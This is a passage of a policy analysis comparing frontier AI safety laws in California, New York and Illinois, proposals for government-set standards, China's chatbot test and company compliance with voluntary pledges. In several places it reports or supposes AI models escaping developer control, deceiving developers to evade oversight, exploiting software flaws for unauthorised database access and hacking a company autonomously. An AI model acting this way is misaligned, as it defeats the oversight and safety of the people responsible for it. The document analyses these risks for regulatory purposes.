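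The statute deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
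- escaped the control of its developer or user

A hacker who closely supervised the model would apparently fall outside the second item.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. So a developer can discount help from its model that people could also get from a textbook, but not help they could get only from a rival's model. This rules out one version of the argument that a second dangerous model adds little harm. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer from writing an escape clause about its rivals into its framework.

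| Duty under SB 53 | Fixed by law | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework | Ten topics it must address | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Follow the framework | Yes, with a fine for departing from it | How precisely the framework is worded |
| Keep it up to date | Review once a year; publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether to change it, and in which direction |
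| Publish a transparency report | By the time of release, with listed contents | Which risk assessments to run and how fully to summarise them |
| Report on risks from internal use | Summaries to the state every three months by default | A different "reasonable" schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A first judgement on whether an event qualifies |
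| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Nothing |
| Explain redactions | Permitted grounds; keep the full text for five years | What to remove on those grounds |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | The design of the channel |

The ten required topics cover most of what existing company frameworks contain. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

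- using national, international and industry standards
- defining capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
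- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to catastrophic risk but sets no minimum for any item. A company must discuss outside testing, for example, but doesn't have to hire a tester. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 2025), the analysis legislators had before the final votes, described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

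The company is free to choose its methods, but it must then follow them. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) stress this combination in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The developer whose model scored 12 percent against a 10 percent bioweapons threshold, and whose filters were unreliable, would break California law by launching it.

The company might avoid a violation by amending its framework first. It has 30 days after a change to publish it, so on a literal reading it could adopt a 20 percent threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and post the new framework four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must both publish and follow its framework, and so cannot rely on one it has not published. The statute does not settle the point. Requiring the company to publish changes before relying on them would have closed this gap with little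 added burden.

Even then, the company would have to disclose the result, because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement with each new or substantially modified model. It can put these in the system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model. A reader could then compare the 12 percent result with the 10 percent threshold published on the company's website. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company.

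#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the bar for reporting is high. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

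Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that such a high bar could leave governments with too little information to prevent later harms. Later events support the warning. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, a company would probably not have to report such a break-in unless someone was hurt or the model deceived its developer. This is a serious gap in a law meant mainly to gather evidence, and Ziosi and colleagues include better incident information among the work California still has to do.

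Staff can supply some of what the reports miss. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for giving the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter.

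These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in September 2025. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

#### Fines and updates

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers, and $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. It is 0.05 percent of the hypothetical $2 billion launch used earlier to illustrate investors' incentives. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a short transparency report, but the penalty clause provides no fine if they don't. SB 53 also creates no procedure for stopping a release.

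Supporters can fairly answer that companies face more than the fine. An official finding that a company broke its own safety plan would attract press coverage and could help shareholders or injured people in other lawsuits. How much this deters companies depends on whether the Attorney General learns of violations, which in turn depends on the quality of the reports and the protection of staff.

SB 53 does contain some numbers that could become outdated. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's compute threshold, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could keep other capable models below the threshold too. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but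 only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the main definition by regulation.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. Both copied California's compute and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December as a step toward a negotiated amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original version. The Illinois General Assembly enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial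 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, described "in detail" | Publish and follow |
| Material changes | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days |
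| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
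| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership and contact filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
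| Sues for the main fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The 72-hour deadline is tighter than California's because it is shorter and can start running once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. But both states also copied California's definition of an incident, so reports will arrive sooner without covering more kinds of event.

New York's most important addition is its new office's power to write regulations implementing the act. The office can also consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or release information after an incident, so it could respond to thin disclosures without new legislation. California has no equivalent. The provision doesn't mention setting capability thresholds or safeguards, so the state has mostly gained the ability to ask for more information.

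New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the running costs. The statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contact people. Unlike a licence, filing doesn't involve the state judging whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus what it owes.

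Illinois's main contribution is the audit, which it delayed until 2028 along with the framework duty. The delay to the framework duty matters less than it might seem because California already requires the same companies to have a framework. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, a small change that should make it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

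### How audits survived only in Illinois

A duty to follow a plan is easier to enforce if someone outside the company checks compliance. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, bills in New York and Illinois would have required annual third-party audits, but California's bill did not yet require them.

On 16 July 2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to add yearly third-party audits, which would check whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025) presented the change as carrying out the California Report's advice on third-party assessment. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the auditing industry, then very young, time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved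 the bill despite renewed objections from technology companies.

Seven weeks later, amendments dated 5 September removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Other changes narrowed the definition of an incident, so that stolen weights no longer counted unless someone was hurt. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". After the changes, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents, while Anthropic was listed in support.

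New York's final text has no audit section either. Illinois legislators had proposed audits in several bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* would have had a "reputable" auditor report each year on whether a developer followed its protocol, and *HB4705* combined audits of large developers with child-safety rules for chatbots. The version that became law moved through the legislature in May 2026 as amendments to SB 315.

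The argument in Illinois was about who would do the auditing. On 13 May the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. New amendments specified who could audit, what the audit should contain and how to protect company secrets. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Another critic complained that Illinois was abandoning a plan for three states to follow the same framework.

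The amendments seem to have won over most doubters. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and on 27 May Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The first Illinois audits are due two years earlier than California's would have been.

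Illinois requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. It must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, although it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

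The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and disclosure duties, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. TechNet's worry about subjective judgements is reasonable, but the amount of judgement required depends largely on how the company writes its framework. If the framework sets a limit of 10 percent on a test, an auditor can easily check whether the company released a model that scored 12 percent. If the company promises only to respond to "significant" risk with "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has little to check against.

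### A low bar, fully met

The main objection to all three laws is that a company can set itself weak standards and still comply fully. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, said that under SB 53 companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", which they must then publish and follow. If the competitor with the 50 percent bioweapons threshold released the 12 percent model with no special safeguards, an Illinois audit would find that it had complied.

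The laws may even encourage companies to set low standards for themselves, much as Coglianese and Lazer's arithmetic predicts for plans that are optional but binding. Companies must write a plan, but they can still write a weak one. Of the three statutes, only New York's directly discourages vagueness, by requiring detail.

Braithwaite's remedy was to have an agency approve each company's rules or send them back, but none of the three states adopted it. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor in Illinois, compared the law to the safeguards that governments built around cars, electricity and air travel. In Braithwaite's account of air travel, though, airlines wrote the procedures for new routes and aviation authorities had to approve them. Illinois requires AI companies to write safety plans but does not require an agency to approve them.

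Supporters reply that publication exposes weak standards. Every large developer has to address the same ten topics, so readers can compare one company's figure of 50 percent with another's 10 percent and ask for an explanation. Readers can also spot evasive answers, because a company can't leave a topic out. A company that wants to relax a strict framework can't do so quietly, since it must publish the new version and justify the change. If it describes a lax plan as strict, it risks a penalty for making a misleading statement.

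This is a good answer to a company that hopes nobody will notice a low bar, but a weaker one to a company that doesn't mind, since few customers are likely to leave over a loose bioweapons threshold. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a bar is low. A threshold of 10 percent on an easy test can be stricter than 5 percent on a hard one, and the company may be allowed to redact the details needed to compare them.

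The case for publishing safety frameworks is strongest when legislators are the intended readers, because they can do the most about a company that sets itself a low bar. If the frameworks show that most companies have settled on a strict threshold and one has not, a legislature can require the strict one, knowing that it is workable. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on this basis, as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that automates AI research, neither of which a company's own framework can do for the state.

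New York and Illinois have partly provided for that next step. Starting in 2028, the New York office must report every year on developments relevant to the act and recommend any changes to it. The Illinois agency must do the same starting in 2029. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations only on the definitions that decide which models and companies SB 53 covers, so if the published frameworks turn out to be weak, the law gives no California agency a specific duty to propose a stronger rule.

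## The case for rules written by government

A developer can comply with California's SB 53 and still release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, if its framework permits the release. Supporters of government-set content want to close that gap by having a public body decide what the framework must contain.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, published a letter on 16 September, while senators were negotiating a federal bill. Twenty organisations signed it, from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding and enforceable standards, and called for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. One signatory, the Secure AI Project, had backed SB 53 a year earlier because it required so little, so at least some supporters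 of a mandated process see it as a first step.

### Conflict of interest, consent, competition and authority

The letter argues mainly that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It accuses them of releasing products that endangered users and of not being fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. The argument is partly a complaint about enforcement, which a mandated process could address.

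The complaint about who sets the rules is harder to answer, and it applies even if everyone is honest. In the bioweapon example, the executives who choose between a 10 percent and a 20 percent threshold also have a launch in three weeks. The evidence is thin enough to support either figure, and they have a financial incentive of a couple of billion dollars to find the case for 20 percent more convincing. A law that makes them follow their framework takes effect only after they have chosen the threshold.

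Two further arguments strengthen the letter's case but do not appear in it. The first is about consent. An airline passenger accepts a small risk in return for a trip, and can refuse. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot user started may never have used the chatbot, and had no way to refuse the risk or charge for it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a release carried an expected harm of $10 billion to the public and only $0.5 billion to the company's investors. A company that sets its own threshold is therefore mostly deciding how much risk other people will bear. Legislatures normally make that decision themselves for dams and nuclear reactors.

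The other argument concerns competition. Suppose two developers both find that their filters leak, and that a delay for repairs would cost each of them $0.2 billion in postponed sales. If only one delays, it also loses $1 billion in business to its rival, and the public is no safer, because an attacker can use the rival's model. If both delay, each values the lower chance of a disaster at $0.5 billion. These figures are invented too, but they produce a familiar trap:

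| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | Gains $0.3 billion | Loses $1.2 billion |
| Company launches | Gains $1 billion | Breaks even |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by launching. So both launch and break even, although each would have gained $0.3 billion if both had waited. A rule that binds both companies lets them wait and keep that gain without having to trust each other. SB 53 can't do this, because the rival may lawfully write itself a looser framework. A common rule also removes the main excuse for an escape clause, at least when the law covers the rivals.

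Elected governments should decide how much danger the public accepts, according to the democratic argument, because voters can remove them. Public opinion favors this view. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. The distrust figure is the better evidence for government-set content, because people can want guardrails without minding who drafts them. The democratic argument is also weaker when a legislature passes a vague law and leaves an agency to set the numerical limits in private.

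### Five things a government can set

The letter doesn't specify what the standards should contain, and "binding standards" can mean rules of very different kinds.

| What government sets | An example | Applied to the bioweapon promise |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on acceptable risk | Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic system failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours | A release may not add more than a stated amount to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack |
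| A required test with a pass mark | China expects at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of prohibited content | Fewer than 10 percent of novices may finish the harmless stand-in task with the model's help |
| A required safeguard | California's SB 1047 would have made developers able to shut a model down | The developer must filter biology questions |
| A licence before release | In June 2026 the Commerce Department required export licences for two Anthropic models | The developer may not launch until an agency approves |
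| A power to stop a model | A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | The launch goes ahead unless an agency intervenes |

A limit on risk comes closest to what the public cares about, and it lets engineers choose how to meet it. But nobody can yet measure the yearly chance that a model will contribute to an attack. Aviation regulators can estimate accident rates from millions of flights, whereas AI developers have had no such catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A required test score can be measured, but it gives developers an incentive to train for the score. A required safeguard, such as a filter, is easy to inspect, but confirming that it exists doesn't show whether it works.

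Licences and stop powers determine who has to act, but they don't by themselves establish which models are too dangerous. The July bill, reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, applies to systems that the Department of Homeland Security deems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Unless the law or the agency defines the harm and the evidence needed, a developer can't tell from the text whether its model could face a shutdown order.

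### The argument for a licence

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is unclear, or the agency hasn't finished reading it, the developer can't release the model. Under a stop power, the developer can release it in the same circumstances, because officials have to learn about the danger and then justify an order before they can intervene. The difference matters most when a mistake is permanent. A shutdown order can't take back pathogen instructions that a novice already has, or model weights that a developer has posted online.

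The idea once had support inside the industry. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules.

Whether a licence is worth its cost depends mostly on how likely a disaster is. At the earlier 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a review that would catch half of the models that would cause one saves an expected $5 billion, more than the entire $2 billion that the launch adds to the company's value. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the review saves only $50 million, and a month's delay could easily cost more. People who disagree about licensing often disagree only about this probability, which no existing test can determine.

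The federal government has already tried something like a licence, using powers that Congress wrote for exports. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, which the Center for American Progress cited as evidence of de facto licensing, covered the Mythos and Fable models and required a licence even to give access to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials acted after learning of a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and agencies from the restriction on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls.

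Supporters of licensing can cite the case as evidence that government can move quickly, since it acted within days and reversed itself within three weeks. The case is less encouraging about legal precision. Mills attributes the reversal to negotiated safeguards, and a rival preparing its own launch could not have learned from that negotiation what it had to do to pass. A licensing law with published criteria would have set out those requirements and given the rival grounds to appeal a refusal.

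### China's pass mark for chatbots

China has had a detailed government-written test for generative AI since 2024. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version, TC260-003, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is available in English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

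The test begins with the training data. A developer samples each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what it collects. Under the reference method, people check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

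To test the finished model, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks concerning political content and discrimination gets at least 50 questions, and the other 14 get at least 20 each. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The rate applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter that cleans up the answers.

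A model could score well on that test by refusing to talk about anything sensitive, so the standard includes a second one. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. It samples at least 300 from each set, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. Western debates about safety tests tend to neglect models that refuse questions they should answer. A regulator writing a bioweapons test would do well to check for this too, since a model that refuses every biology question is useless to a hospital.

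The standard is limited as a model for governing catastrophic risk because it mainly concerns prohibited content. Its first category is content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the 31 listed risks is about helping someone build a weapon. In one sentence, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this instruction. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter that contained it.

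The 90 percent pass mark would also be far too low for weapons. If a model answered one in ten requests for help with a pathogen, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same pass mark makes sense for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm. For bioweapons, a regulator would have to base the pass mark on how many attempts a determined person will make.

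#### Legal force

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, and its numbers differ in status. The 90 percent rate is in the main text, which uses "shall" for what providers must ensure, while the 2,000 questions and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference". The refusal rates were in the main text of the 2024 version.

The standard gets most of its practical force from binding regulations, the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document that makes those measures more specific and practical. The 2024 version states that a provider filing its service with the authorities under the measures should carry out the assessment and submit the report. The 2025 standard also supports filing, primarily for services able to shape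 public opinion or mobilise people. A company that ignored a "recommended" test would have trouble completing a filing that relies on it.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Georgetown University research centre's page for the translation, warns that it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

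The companies also keep more discretion than is apparent from the numbers. They write the test questions themselves and can make them easy or hard. Under the 2024 version, they could also run the assessment in-house if three responsible managers signed the report. They could depart from a requirement if they proved that another measure was equally safe. So even a standard near the rules end of the spectrum leaves part of the drafting to the developer.

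### American proposals since SB 1047

No American law yet sets a catastrophic risk limit or a pass mark for frontier models. Several bills have proposed other kinds of government-set content, and some, including the FRONTIER Act and the outline of a SAFE AI Act, combine the three governance models.

California's SB 1047 got furthest, reaching Governor Newsom's desk in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown. It would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol, as SB 53 now requires, and hire an outside auditor each year. The bill's central rule was a standard of care that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or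 materially enabling one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and cyberattacks doing at least $500 million in damage.

The care standard would have changed the outcome for the competitor with the 50 percent bioweapons threshold. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that releasing the 12 percent model was unreasonable even if the competitor's framework allowed it. The competitor could have replied that 12 percent on an imperfect stand-in was a reasonable risk. The legislature would therefore have limited risk but left courts to decide where the limit lay, probably after a release and possibly after a disaster.

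Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it chose which AI models to regulate by size and cost and ignored where people used them. Thresholds raise this problem under all three governance models. CSIS reports that the shutdown duty was also among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer state bills contained one. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, concluded too early that the kill switch had lost traction. The Homeland Security bill followed in July, and on 18 September Newsom himself issued an executive order that, as Mills reports, directed officials to explore a kill switch.

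That same month, senators were discussing a federal version of the care standard. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it deemed unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

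The draft would also block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which the coalition letter urged Congress to avoid. The trade would make sense for the letter's signatories only if the federal standard were clearly stronger than the state laws it displaced, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a text to judge this by. The duty of care might prove stricter than SB 53, or it might require little more than good record-keeping.

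The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, is easier to classify. Mills describes it as requiring developers to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would evaluate whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This goes further than the president's June order, under which access is voluntary and the tests cover only hacking. But a duty to give the government access is a process requirement, because the company still decides how to respond to a bad result unless that result also bars the release.

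| Proposal | Content government would set | Process government would require |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Ability to shut a model down; no release that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Written safety protocol; yearly outside audit |
| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risk; power to block unsafe models | Proof of reasonable precautions on request; testing by government auditors |
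| American AI Security Act | None through the access duty alone | Full access for the National Security Agency before release |

None of the three contains a number comparable to China's 90 percent. American drafters have preferred words such as "reasonable" and "unsafe". These go out of date more slowly than a number, but developers can learn much less from them in advance about what is required.

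The Senate draft had poor prospects even before the election. On 14 September, President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, because existing powers were adequate. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

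### Cost, capture and open models

The most obvious objection to government-set content is its cost, and delay is probably the largest part of that cost. Suppose a 30-day review holds up the $2 billion launch. If the company earns the same money a month later, it loses about $16 million at a 10 percent annual cost of capital. If the model would have had only six months on the market before a better one replaced it, the delay removes a sixth of its commercial life, and the company loses about $330 million. Users also lose, because the review delays every safe model as well as the dangerous ones.

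Supporters reply that the rules would apply to a handful of very large developers, which already run most of the tests. They add that when every developer faces the same wait, none loses customers to a domestic rival because of it. This is a good answer for companies under the same law, but they could still lose customers to a foreign competitor that doesn't have to wait. The agency would also need enough staff to finish in 30 days, which would cost the public more than the small federal testing centre does now.

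#### Capture by large firms

Firms can capture their regulator, meaning gain control of it, in two ways. Large companies may welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and OpenAI's early enthusiasm for licensing raises the suspicion that it had this motive. Large companies may also end up writing the rules because they have the expertise. China's standard lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among its drafting organisations, so companies can have considerable influence over government rules they must obey.

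High thresholds are the usual remedy for the first kind. A revenue threshold like SB 53's spares start-ups most compliance costs, but this includes start-ups with dangerous models. A government can guard against the second kind by hiring its own testers, publishing drafts for comment and making officials explain changes that tighten or loosen the rules.

Industry capture of government rules could make things worse, even though, as supporters can point out, companies already write the content under the other two models. A lax framework binds only the company that wrote it, and critics can compare it with stricter ones. If the same company gets its lax threshold into a regulation, rivals may stop exceeding it and the company's release gains official approval.

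#### Open models

Developers of open models face the greatest risk from several of these rules. They can't shut down copies on other people's computers or stop users from removing the safeguards. A broad duty of care might make them liable for what other people do with a modified version. If they stopped releasing models as a result, researchers and small companies that can't afford to train a frontier model would lose access to one they can study and adapt.

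The final version of SB 1047 answered part of this objection. Its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer still controlled, and its cost threshold excluded nearly all small developers. The harder problem is that anyone can copy and modify an open model, which makes it valuable but also makes a mistaken release irreversible. If an open model would help a novice build a weapon, a rule is useful only if it applies before the weights go online. The case for a licence is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, even though a licence burdens open models more.

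How much the burden improves safety depends on what else an attacker can download. The best open models are now Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. An American licence could stop an American company from releasing dangerous weights, but an attacker could still get an equivalent a few months later. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open models on government systems, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading one. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to patch software or strengthen the screening of DNA orders. For longer protection, the United States would need China to limit the help its models give with weapons as well, and the current Chinese standard has no test for that.

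## Do companies keep pledges that no one enforces?

The case for binding rules is much weaker if companies keep their promises anyway. The first AI safety pledges are more than three years old, so there is a record to check, though most of it comes from what companies have published about themselves. Researchers have also studied the results of comparable promises that two older industries made decades ago.

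### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the eight promises that companies made to the White House. It breaks the promises into 30 indicators, based on their wording, and scores all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earns a point if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what the indicator requires. Leaks, news reports and outside tests don't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

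Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams. The researchers gave a point to each company that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection qualified. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen a different standard.

On average, companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

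| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 6 | 74% |
| Non-members | 10 | 41% |

The July 2023 signatories scored much higher than the September group, but probably not because they signed early. The first group consists of the six Frontier Model Forum members plus Inflection, and Inflection scored only 37 percent, below the September average. The divide seems to be between the biggest developers and everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the promises better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without the pledge.

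Companies scored highest on the promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that generate sound or images and got most of the points automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84 percent. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them promote those models.

Companies scored lowest on securing unreleased model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each got two points out of three. The average score for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested their models for every kind of danger listed in the White House text.

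### What public documents miss

A company can score low and still have kept its word, because only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, since describing its defences could help a thief. It may also share safety information with a government that keeps it confidential. The 17 percent therefore probably understates how well companies protect their weights. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse low scores, since at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

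Scores also go out of date. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had testing agreements with a federal centre. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements.

Other features of the method push scores up. The researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of their conduct, and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was also doing something that undermined the promise. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could also earn points for attacking its own models without showing that it had fixed the flaws it found.

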